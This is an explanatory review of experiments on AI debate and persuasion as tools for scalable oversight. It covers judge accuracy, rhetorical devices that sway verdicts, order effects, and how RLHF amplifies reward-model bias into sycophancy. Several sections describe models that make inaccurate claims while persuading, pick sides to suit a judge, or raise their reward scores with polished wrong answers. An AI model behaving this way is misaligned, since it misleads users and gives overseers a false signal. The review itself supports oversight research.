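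Models were most persuasive when the researchers instructed them to use facts and evidence. This moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Personalising the argument added less than half a point. Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate, but accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. For one version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instruction moved opinion by 15.9 points. In these conversations, the models made 22 claims on average, and nearly 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

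The false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it made more false claims but became no more persuasive. The falsehoods may just be a by-product of making so many claims.

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this idea about volume more directly, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI models moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited a model to the length and speed of human messages, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against the AI.

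Across the human and AI conditions, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, although there were only 13 conditions to compare. People's impression that the other side had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). Checking 37 claims in a typical 14-minute conversation would have left about 23 seconds for each.

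Confident wording did not explain the AI models' advantage here. The models used fewer words of certainty or emphasis than the human persuaders, though they also hedged less. It therefore remains unclear how much a confident tone alone misleads people. There is better evidence that the number of claims, a surface cue like the number of citations, misleads them.

### A member of the public and a paid judge

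The quiz is closer to judging factual answers than the political experiments, which asked for opinions, because someone who comes to support a policy has not necessarily made a mistake. The quiz shows that a persuasive model can mislead people who can't look anything up, even when they are paid for correct answers.

Persuasion fades, which matters less for training than for public opinion. When Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of talking to an AI model had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a rater records a preference label within minutes, while the effect is strongest, and the reward model trains on that label even if the rater later changes their mind.

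Members of the public can also leave a conversation whenever they like, whereas raters are paid to read to the end. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that many people would sit through a long, fact-heavy political conversation with a chatbot without being paid.

In principle, a judge who sees many answers from one system could learn to distrust it, as the quiz takers began to. Standard RLHF makes this harder by hiding which model wrote an answer, and a project can't tell its raters when they were wrong if nobody knows the right answer. In debate, the judge at least hears from an opponent, but Recchia and colleagues point out that a judge who knows or can guess which answer the AI system favours may still lean towards it before the debate begins. They suggest testing for this by showing judges the system's answer first.

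## Experiments with people judging AI debates

An opponent with a reason to look for the mistake might have helped the freelancers who spent 20 minutes on each of GPT-4's answers. Since 2022, researchers have tested whether people judge better when a second debater argues back. The first experiments used questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories of around 5,000 words. The debaters know the story but the judge hasn't read it, which stands in for the gap in knowledge between an expert AI system and its supervisor. The researchers still know which answer is right.

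### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, asked people who knew a story to write one convincing argument for the right answer to a question about it and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole story then saw both. The arguments did not make the judges more accurate, but short extracts that people had picked from the story did.

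With only one argument per side, neither side answers the other, so *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), from the same group, added a round of counter-arguments. Judges were still about as accurate without the arguments as with them.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) reported the first positive result in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They hired students who debated competitively, according to Julian Michael's 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The students argued over several rounds and could reveal short quotations from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time.

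The advantage disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the students. Judges were then right 78% of the time after a debate and 80% after a consultancy. Michael and colleagues think debate improves with skill because a skilled opponent exposes more, while a skilled lone adviser makes consultancy worse by hiding more. They traced about half of the errors in the human consultancies to advisers who withheld the relevant evidence from the judge.

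That explanation is plausible, but the statistical evidence for it is weak. The study compared four settings, and only the gap between 84% and 74% was statistically significant. If debate and consultancy were equally good, a gap that large would appear by chance about 4% of the time, and the chance of finding at least one such gap grows with the number of comparisons.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) produced stronger evidence in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used AI debaters throughout and hired 21 people to judge them. Each debate had three rounds, in which the models argued for their answers, quoted the story and criticised each other.

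| What the human judge had | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The question and two answers | 60% |
| A consultancy | 76% |
| A debate | 88% |

Khan and colleagues also made their debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the one an AI judge rated most convincing. This helped debaters more when they were arguing for the right answer, and the judges became more accurate. But both sides improved together, so the result provides little evidence about debates in which only one side becomes more persuasive.

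### How much the verified quotes contributed

The judges in Khan and colleagues' study could not read the story, but they had a tool that marked a quotation as verified if the same words appeared in the text. Kenton and colleagues' study used a similar tool.

Suppose the question is whether a ship's mechanic in a story trusts the onboard computer. One debater quotes the mechanic saying "I'd trust that machine with my life", and the software marks the line as verified. The other debater quotes the next sentence, in which the mechanic laughs and pulls out the computer's plug. The software confirms only that both quotations are in the story. The judge has to recognize from the second that the first was a joke.

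The tool and the judge can therefore fail separately. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a theory of people checking AI arguments. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through when the person does it properly, and on how often the person does it wrongly. A person will almost never make a mistake when matching quotations to a story, but this check can still let many false claims through, because a long story contains real sentences that seem to favour the wrong answer.

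Much of the success in these experiments seems to come from showing the judge the right passage. In the 2022 experiments, extracts from the story helped, but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues reviewed debates that judges had got wrong and found that two-thirds of the errors came from the debater with the right answer choosing poor quotations.

Experiments with AI judges suggest the same thing. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can see the passage. If debate mainly helped judges reason about a text, it should help nearly as much when they have the text. A more direct test would be to give people the same debates with the verification marks removed.

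Finding the one relevant sentence in 5,000 words is still real help, and a supervisor of AI systems will often need it. But the judges in these experiments did not have to check whether quotations were real, as many readers of web pages and AI answers fail to do. The experiments therefore show how well people judge once a reliable tool has checked the quotations for them.

Khan and colleagues found that AI judges gave too little weight to verified quotations and believed unverified ones despite warnings, until the researchers rewrote the instructions. The AI judges also favoured longer arguments and were influenced by which answer came first.

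### Tasks with nothing hidden

A future AI system may have read things its supervisors haven't, and it may also be better than they are at mathematics, programming or logic. Kenton and colleagues therefore added tasks of these kinds, along with questions about images, to the reading questions. On most of the added tasks, the debaters had no text that the judge lacked, but they were more capable models. The judges were weaker AI models, not people.

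Debate beat consultancy on every kind of task, but it did not consistently beat leaving the judge to answer alone. It helped when the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, and the results on the other tasks were mixed. Debate could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model. Stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in earlier work.

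Consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser is assigned the wrong answer half the time. Kenton and colleagues also let the AI system choose which answer to defend, as it would in real use. Judges were then less likely to accept a wrong answer after a debate than after a consultancy.

The disappointing comparison with unaided language-model judges may not apply to people. Kenton and colleagues suggest that judging a debate may be unfamiliar to language models because developers train them mostly to answer questions directly. People have some practice at listening to two sides of an argument.

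Elasky and colleagues found a similar limit. On code and logic problems, debate helped an AI judge only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In a post about this work, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, they ask whether the judge treats a criticism as a claim to verify or as testimony.

If a critic in a debate says that a program crashes when given an empty list, the judge can check by working through the program with an empty list. A judge who instead thinks less of the program because a capable critic complained is relying on the speaker. That fails in a debate because a critic rewarded for winning would complain about a correct program too.

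### Judges who already have a view

Belief bias was one of the original worries about human judges, but few people have strong feelings about a science-fiction story they haven't read. Michael and colleagues acknowledged this limit on their results. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject where many people had already made up their minds.

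Researchers surveyed 650 people about COVID-19 and selected 68 as judges, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. A mainstream view did not guarantee the right answer. For example, someone who believes firmly in masks might reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical masks do.

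Each session took about 11 minutes:

1. The judge marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100.
2. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides for three rounds. In a consultancy, one copy argued for whichever side the researchers had given it.
3. The judge could ask questions between rounds.
4. The judge answered again and wrote a justification.

The AI systems had reference sources for each claim and cited them. Each judge completed several sessions, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

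| Judges | Before and after a debate | Before and after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Mainstream judges and sceptics both gained about seven points in accuracy from debate. The more widely publicised figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are how much higher each group's final accuracy was after debate than after consultancy. The two figures differ mainly because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. The sceptics' 4.7-point difference was not statistically significant.

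The final version of the paper adds human judgments of claims about climate change. Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage over consultancy ranged from 4 to 10 points across the two subjects, with the 10-point advantage on the COVID-19 claims.

Judges' accuracy depended heavily on which side the lone adviser argued. The published counts imply that judges were right in about 84% of consultancies when the adviser defended the truth and 37% when it didn't. When a judge started with the right answer and the adviser argued against it, the judge gave it up about half the time. Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one much less often in debates (8.6%) than in consultancies (22.9%).

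Based on these figures, if judges kept behaving the same way, a single adviser that was right 70% of the time would bring them to about 70% accuracy, the same as debate. An adviser that was right 90% of the time would bring them to about 79%. Debate therefore helps mainly when the adviser may often be wrong or dishonest, and a developer who needs scalable oversight often can't tell whether that is the case.

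Judges were also better calibrated after debates than after consultancies. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so their confidence was only slightly more informative than a constant 50% after debates and less informative after consultancies. In both settings, they were most overconfident when they felt most certain.

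Judges who began at least 70% confident in a wrong answer switched to the right one in a third of the debates and 42% of the consultancies, a difference that chance could explain. In this study, debate helped mainly by making judges less likely to abandon right answers.

### Unfamiliar claims and no documents

In October 2026, Carro and colleagues published the largest test of debate on people with mistaken beliefs, with 507 participants. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that the public may not know well, such as supersonic passenger aircraft and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules).

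Roughly half of the participants held a correct general belief about their topic, and half held a mistaken one. For instance, someone who thought that supersonic airliners had never existed had to choose between the true statement that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market and the false statement that it supported exploratory research. The mistaken belief makes the false statement more attractive.

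Participants chose a statement and gave their confidence, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. The debaters had no documents that the participants lacked, and no tool verified anything they said. Each participant judged only one debate, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

| What participants did | Before | After the debate or consultancy | After discussion |
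|---|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then talked with other participants | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Read a debate, then answered a different question on the topic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Questioned a consultant | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |

Only the rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate.

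The fourth row of the table comes from a test of whether debate also corrects a person's beliefs about related questions. For example, someone who reads a debate about 1970s policy and realises that supersonic airliners existed should also do better on a question about the crash of one in 2000. Carro and colleagues think the benefit carried over. The estimate is above chance, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 49% to 67%, so the result is also compatible with guessing.

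### A group that started below chance

One group's starting accuracy of 41.3% is surprisingly low, since people who guess between two statements are right about half the time. The other four groups started at 50% to 52%. The false statements were meant to appeal to people with mistaken beliefs, but those beliefs probably don't explain the difference, because all five groups had about the same mix of beliefs.

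Bad luck is another reasonable explanation for this group's low score before the debate. The published percentages imply that the group had 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. If 92 people guessed at random, 38 or fewer would be right about one time in 17, and this could have happened in any of the five groups. If luck was part of the reason, some of the improvement would have come without any debate, because a group that guesses again tends to score closer to 50%. It is hard to say how much, because many people repeat their first answer when asked twice, and no group answered twice with nothing in between.

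Comparing only the final scores avoids this problem but gives weaker evidence. The debate group finished nine points above the consultancy group. With groups of this size, a gap at least that large would appear about a quarter of the time even if the two protocols worked equally well.

A better estimate comes from combining everyone who answered the same question again after reading a debate but before any discussion. The percentages imply 324 such people in three groups. About 48% of them were right before the debate and 59% after it. They started close to chance, so a lucky or unlucky start can't explain much of the change. Debate probably did help, by closer to ten percentage points than sixteen.

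Ten points is a useful gain from 600 words of argument. But about four people in ten still chose the false statement after an equally capable opponent had argued against it. A reward model trained on their verdicts would get a signal that was right more often than not but contained many errors, and the experiment doesn't show how many of those errors are in the same direction.

Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no subject specialists verified them. The researchers also required each debater to keep to one general position throughout, to stop the models from drifting into agreement. Without that rule, a debater might concede the general point and defend a narrower claim, which could be harder for a judge to assess.

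### Votes and discussion among judges

Irving and Askell asked in 2019 whether groups judge better than individuals. Voting can help a lot when the individual judges are already good. When Khan and colleagues combined the verdicts of several people who had read the same debates, accuracy was as high as 98%, compared with 88% for single judges.

Carro and colleagues' judges were much less accurate to begin with. The researchers grouped verdicts they had already collected and counted each group's votes in two ways, once with every judge counting equally and once with more confident judges counting for more.

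| | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The weighted vote was the most accurate protocol in the study, but most of its 19-point improvement came from the debate. After reading a debate, the same people judging alone were correct about 61% of the time. Voting added one point, and weighting the votes by confidence added three more.

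Condorcet's theorem predicts that majority voting gives judges like these a small gain in accuracy. If three independent judges are each right 61% of the time, their majority is right about 66% of the time. The theorem also predicts that voting lowers accuracy when each judge is right less than half the time. Before the debate, the individuals in these groups were right about 47% of the time, and their majority vote was right 43% of the time.

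The weighted vote did better because judges' confidence partly tracked their accuracy. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts with a confidence of at least 75, accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. At a threshold of 85 it was 75%, with 28% of the verdicts left. Misled people in these debates tended to be less confident, and in the two-weight model, that is when giving confident judges more weight helps. It would be risky to assume the same elsewhere, since Recchia and colleagues' freelancers grew more confident in wrong answers as they did their research. Even Carro and colleagues' most confident judges were overconfident.

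In some sessions, two to four participants discussed the debate for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. This did not improve their accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. Accuracy rose by about three percentage points among people who discussed the debate with two AI models, one arguing for each statement, but the gain was not statistically significant. For a developer, having people vote without meeting would be cheaper than holding a discussion and apparently no less accurate.

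Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges suggest how discussion can make judgments less accurate. The researchers instructed some judges to hold the correct general belief and others the mistaken one. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, those in the minority often adopted the majority's view, whether or not it was right. Requiring a panel of three to reach consensus lowered accuracy from 49% to 44%.

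| Panels of seven AI judges | Minority judges who gave up a right answer | Minority judges who gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Different models with different personas | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Discussion raised the accuracy of the mixed panels from 58% to 64%. This fits the prediction by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that a diverse jury resists shared errors better than a uniform one. The result does not show what kind of diversity is needed, because the mixed panels varied both the underlying model and the invented personal background each judge was told to adopt. Increasing the panel size from three judges to seven made no reliable difference.

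### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

AI judges are cheap enough to run on thousands of debates, so it would be useful if they responded to debate as people do. The evidence on whether they do is inconsistent. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges personas, with backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs modelled on those of real people. These judges were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for the human judges and 69.8% for AI judges without personas.

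Carro and colleagues found no such advantage. They tested eight models, and the table shows how six of them did when given no belief to adopt.

| AI judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

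Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant. Most of these models knew far more about the topics than the human participants did, so they had little to learn from a debate, and it could mislead them. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

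Instructing a model to hold a mistaken belief did not make it behave like a mistaken person. Given such an instruction, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. The instruction was to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to revise that view if the debate gave good enough reasons. Some of the model's failure to correct its answers may therefore come from how it interpreted the instruction. A protocol still needs a trial with people, whether it passes or fails with AI judges.

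### What separates the better results from the weaker ones

The table gives the human results unless otherwise noted. "Unaided" means the judge's accuracy without a debate, whether the researchers measured it in a separate condition or before the debate began.

| Study | Judge | Task | Source access | Baseline | Result with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one and two turns | People | Questions about a story | Debaters knew the story, judges had not read all of it | No arguments | No improvement |
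| Michael and colleagues | People | Questions about a story | Judges saw only quotations | Consultancy 74% with student debaters, 80% with GPT-4 | 84% with students, 78% with GPT-4 |
| Khan and colleagues | People | Questions about a story | Judges saw quotations that software had verified | Unaided 60%, consultancy 76% | 88% |
| Kenton and colleagues | AI models | Reading, mathematics, code, logic, images | Hidden text in the reading tasks only | Unaided, consultancy | Better than consultancy throughout, better than unaided mainly with hidden text |
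| Rahman and colleagues | People | COVID-19 claims | Debaters had reference sources and cited them | Unaided 63%, consultancy 60% | 70% |
| Carro and colleagues | People | Unfamiliar science and technology | No documents | Unaided 41%, consultancy 49% | 58% |

People were most accurate when software verified the quotations, less accurate when debaters cited sources, and least accurate when debaters relied only on their own words. The source check may not explain the whole pattern, because the tasks also differed in other ways. The answer to a question about a story is in the story, and one or two sentences may settle it, whereas a claim about the effects of a virus can depend on several studies that disagree. Khan and colleagues' 21 judges also had far more practice than participants who saw a single debate.

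Source access can't be the whole explanation either, since Carro and colleagues' participants gained something without it. A debater can point out a contradiction or mention a fact that the judge recognises, and neither requires a document. Two copies of a model with the same information can also present it to a judge who lacks it. The judge then has to decide which debater's account to believe and, with nothing to look up, relies mostly on plausibility.

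The debaters in all these experiments argued in ordinary prose, and none had to follow the stricter protocols that carry formal guarantees. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) study this looser format in *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*. A judge of a free-form debate has to identify which of many claims the dispute depends on and decide whether that claim is true.

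In most of these experiments, the researchers also told each debater which answer to defend. Carro and colleagues point out that their results therefore describe how well judges do on average over a fixed set of statements. Their debaters did not know what the judge believed and could not look for the statements on which people are easiest to fool.

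## Experiments that make one debater more persuasive without better evidence

When Khan and colleagues made their AI debaters more persuasive, both sides improved together. But training may not always improve both sides equally. One debater could find a way of arguing that persuades judges before its opponent does, or a trick might help a wrong answer more than a right one. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to human verdicts when only one debater has such an advantage.

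### Two suspects and one rhetorical device

The researchers took four short detective stories with known culprits. In each debate, one AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect whom many readers of the story had also blamed. The debate had three stages, with one turn per side in each:

1. Each side retold the case, choosing true facts that favoured its accusation.
2. Each side argued that its suspect was guilty.
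3. Each side rebutted the other's accusation.

In one story, a diamond necklace vanishes from a bed during a cocktail party. Marks in the thick carpet from the culprit's pointed heels are the clue against her. The innocent suspect is a colonel whose baggy suit has large pockets that could have hidden the necklace.

Liu and colleagues generated one ordinary debate per story and then 64 altered versions. In each altered version, one side used one of four rhetorical devices in its argument and rebuttal, while the other side's words stayed the same. The side using the device accused the culprit in half of the altered versions and the innocent suspect in the other half. Debaters could interpret the evidence as they liked but were told not to invent any.

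The analysis covers 369 people who each judged one debate. Of these, 297 judged an altered debate and 72 judged an ordinary one. They earned a small bonus for picking the side that accused the real culprit. They never saw the story itself, and no tool verified the debaters' claims about it, so they had to rely on the debaters' facts and judge the reasoning.

| Device | What the debater does | Shift towards that debater | 95% interval |
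|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Keeps returning to one early point as the standard for judging the rest | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | Relies on a common kind of faulty reasoning | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | Describes ordinary facts in technical or legal language | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | Argues at greater length and adds another reason | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
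| All four pooled | | 8.6 points | 2.9 to 14.2 |

No single device had a statistically significant effect, since only about 75 people judged each one. When the results were pooled, the devices clearly moved verdicts towards the side that used them. There is too little data to say whether one device works better than another.

The length device added a relevant reason based on facts from the story, so a judge could sensibly give it some weight. The other three devices added no evidence, and their estimates average about eight points.

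One of the seven fallacies is accepting or rejecting a claim solely because of its origin, which is a misuse of provenance. For example, a debater might dismiss a laboratory result because of who funded the laboratory, without saying what is wrong with the result. Judges who have learned to ask where claims come from might be more susceptible to this fallacy, but the 76 people who saw fallacies were spread over too many kinds to test this.

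### From 60% to 51%

Liu and colleagues estimated the pooled effect with a logistic model:

P(first speaker wins) = σ(α + βX)

σ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. X is 1 if the first speaker has the device, −1 if the second speaker has it, and 0 if neither does. The estimate of β is 0.366, so a device multiplies its user's odds of winning by e^0.366, or about 1.44.

Suppose the honest side would win 60% of the time without any devices, or odds of 1.5 to 1. If the liar gets a device, the honest side's odds fall to 1.5 / 1.44, or about 1.04, and it wins about 51% of the time. If the honest side gets the device instead, its odds rise to about 2.16 and it wins about 68% of the time. Given the uncertainty in β, the 51% could be anywhere from 45% to 57%.

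The loss is larger for a panel. The same drop in each judge's accuracy, from 60% to 51%, lowers the accuracy of a majority vote by 101 independent judges from about 98% to about 58%.

The judges in the experiment did worse than those in the example. They picked the right side about 52% of the time in both ordinary and altered debates, which is close to guessing. People with so little evidence to judge by may be easier to sway than people who have seen decisive evidence. According to the formula, a device would cut a 90% chance of winning only to about 86%, but the experiment included no debates that one-sided, so it did not test this.

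The model also assumes that a device helps either speaker equally, but in the raw figures the benefit looks unequal. The first speaker won 71% of verdicts in the ordinary debates, 67% when it had the device and 50% when its opponent did. The 8.6 points are half the gap between the last two figures. Compared with the ordinary debates, only the second speaker seems to have gained from a device. Only 72 people judged the ordinary debates, so this difference between the speakers could be due to chance.

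### An opponent who never answers the device

Debate relies on an opponent to expose bad arguments, but in this experiment the opponent had no chance to do so. Its rebuttal answered the basic accusation and stayed the same whether or not the accuser used a device. No debater pointed out a fallacy, put the jargon into plain words, or answered an added reason. Liu and colleagues conclude that presentation can sway judges even when the other side can respond, but their design tests only devices that go unchallenged. A skilled opponent might reduce the effect if the judge followed the objection.

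The experiments also never gave the same persuasive device to both sides. Two debaters trained on the same judge's verdicts might both learn to use jargon, for example, and the effects could cancel out. The experiments are therefore more informative about periods in training when one side has found a device that the other hasn't.

Before people saw the altered debates, six AI models judged each one. The researchers kept a debate only if at least one model moved towards the side with the device and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from devices that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and an average attempt might have a smaller effect. This selection is partly realistic for oversight, because training also keeps whatever wins. But the researchers told the debaters to use the devices, and the study does not show that debaters would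 discover them through training.

The setting was fictional, and judges had no documents to open. In a dispute about medicine or engineering, a judge might be able to look up a technical term or test a claim, but might also know less about the subject than the average person knows about parties and stolen necklaces.

### Which judges resisted

After giving their verdicts, the judges said whether they had noticed biased arguing and which side had done more of it. Of the 297 who saw an altered debate, 88 (30%) named the side with the device. These judges had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges.

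Noticing the device may have helped them discount it. But people who have just voted against a debater may also be more likely to call that debater biased, and the order of the questions makes this hard to rule out. Judges were also poor at telling when a device was present. About 49% of those who saw an ordinary debate reported bias, compared with 55% of those who saw an altered one.

The people who named the right side were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). This is expected given the design, in which half of the devices supported the truth. Ignoring a device therefore prevents about as many right verdicts as wrong ones. It would improve accuracy only if dishonest debaters used devices more often than honest ones.

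The most confident judges were right less than half the time, and more confident judges were slightly more likely to side with the debater who had the device. Giving confident judges' votes more weight, as Carro and colleagues (2026) did, probably would not have helped here.

People who had judged or taken part in debates did no better than others, and neither did people who said they were familiar with the device they faced. People who knew detective stories well were right less often than those who didn't (42% versus 58%), but this was one of many comparisons and could easily be due to chance.

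Liu and colleagues also analysed 242 written explanations. Judges who based their verdict mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. Nearly all of this advantage comes from the necklace story, so it is weak support for teaching judges to rely on physical evidence. In that story, judges who cited physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases. The others were right in 4 of 16, and many of them were drawn to the colonel's pockets. In another story, about a missing quarterback, judges who cited physical evidence were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Only three judges cited it in the remaining two stories combined.

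Paying attention to physical evidence did not protect judges from the devices. In the altered debates, judges who cited physical evidence sided with the debater who had the device 69% of the time, compared with 62% for all judges who wrote an explanation. Debaters can use jargon or a fallacy to argue about physical evidence, such as a heel mark, as easily as to argue about a motive.

### Speaking first and speaking last

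Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. In the ordinary debates, the gap was wider, at 75% versus 32%. Speaking first seems to have helped a debater at least as much as any of the devices did. The first speaker introduces the case to a judge who has never heard of it, and may settle what the judge thinks it is about.

However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so judges might have done better on the first two because those stories were easier. Other evidence suggests they weren't. On the website 5-Minute Mystery, where readers vote on each suspect, 82% and 58% of the votes on the culprits in the first two stories were for guilt, compared with 88% and 66% in the other two. The six AI judges also did worse on the ordinary debates about the first two stories.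 The advantage of speaking first is therefore probably real, but four stories are too few to measure it well.

AI judges are not all biased in the same direction. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates between four AI models on 145 moral and other subjective questions, in two formats, with a fifth model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the only judge. In sequential debate, the second speaker reads the first speaker's argument before replying and has the last word. In simultaneous debate, both sides write each round without seeing the other's argument for that round.

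In the sequential debates, the judge favoured the second speaker in five of the six model pairings, by a margin far larger than chance would explain. Each pairing had 290 debates, and the two models took turns going first. In this format, the second speaker can make a final point that nobody gets to answer.

Carro and colleagues (2026) found the opposite preference, for whichever side appeared first, when they showed simultaneous debates to three small open-source AI judges. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, was right 83% of the time when the correct side appeared first and 42% when it appeared second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect. The detective debates resemble this format more than the sequential one, because the second speaker could not respond to anything the first had just written. That may be why people also favoured whoever came first.

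Order can matter inside a group of debaters too. Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026), in *When Order Matters*, had one strong AI model and two weaker ones argue in turn and then vote, with no separate judge. When the two sides began with different answers and the group settled on one of them, it chose the strong model's answer 80% of the time if that model had spoken first and 59% if it had spoken last. Accuracy differed much less, at 68.8% against 66.4%.

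Developers can easily correct for order in simultaneous debates by showing half of the judges the arguments in one order and the rest the reverse. Sequential arguments would make no sense if swapped, so developers have to run the whole debate again with the other side opening. Either way, balancing the order stops training from rewarding a debater for its position. It doesn't make individual judges more accurate, since accuracies of 63% and 41% still average only 52%.

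### Arguments that the debater does not believe

A debater who knows about the judge can also choose a side to suit them. Carro and colleagues (2025) first measured each model's own view by asking the same questions repeatedly and in different words. They then told the model that its judge was a person likely to hold the opposite view, and let it pick a side. All four models abandoned their own position much more often than when they knew nothing about the judge.

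The judge in the debates was told to be objective. Debaters won more often when they argued for what they had said they believed, which fits the hope that honest positions are easier to defend. But when the researchers asked another AI model, GPT-5-chat, to compare arguments that the same debater had made for and against its own view, GPT-5-chat tended to rate the arguments against that view as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence.

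A judge who scores arguments on clarity and apparent support could therefore favour the ones the debater doesn't believe. Carro and colleagues (2025) suggest that lying may take more effort and so produce more elaborate arguments, as it can in people, but they doubt how far this comparison holds. The questions had no agreed answers, so their experiment can't show whether either AI judge was wrong.

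Sincere debaters may also have won because the judge already agreed with them. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the same answer to a given question about 85% of the time, regardless of which models were debating and which side each took. If AI models tend to share moral views, a debater arguing for its own belief would usually also be arguing for the judge's.

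## What reward models and trained systems learn from judges' errors

In the detective-story debates, researchers told the AI debaters which rhetorical devices to use. A policy in training instead gets only a score for each answer. If judges tend to prefer polished answers, the reward model can learn that bias and pass it on to the policy, and the bias can grow at both steps.

### How optimisation enlarges a small bias

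In the earlier Bradley-Terry example, the reward model scored the polished wrong aspirin answer half a point above the plain correct one. Suppose a policy can write only these two answers and starts out writing the wrong one 10% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what happens when training raises the score but penalises drift from the starting model. With an ideal training algorithm, the result is:

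new probability = old probability × e^(β × score) / Z

β is the optimisation pressure, which is higher when the penalty for drift is weaker. Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

| Optimisation pressure β | How often the policy writes the polished wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 94% |

The reward model's error is half a point in every row. Training multiplies the effect of that error, so the policy's accuracy falls from 90% to below 10%. The policy's average score rises throughout training, so a developer who watched only the score would think the policy was steadily improving.

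The same thing happens if the developer skips this training, draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With 10 draws, the chance that at least one is the polished wrong answer is 65%, and with 50 draws it is over 99%.

The result also depends on how often the policy gave the wrong answer before training. If it did so once in 10,000 times, a pressure of 10 would raise that to about 1.5%. Shapira and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about *sycophancy*, the tendency to endorse a user's beliefs even when they are false. A model that is confident in its own knowledge rarely echoes a user's mistake, so training has little to amplify.

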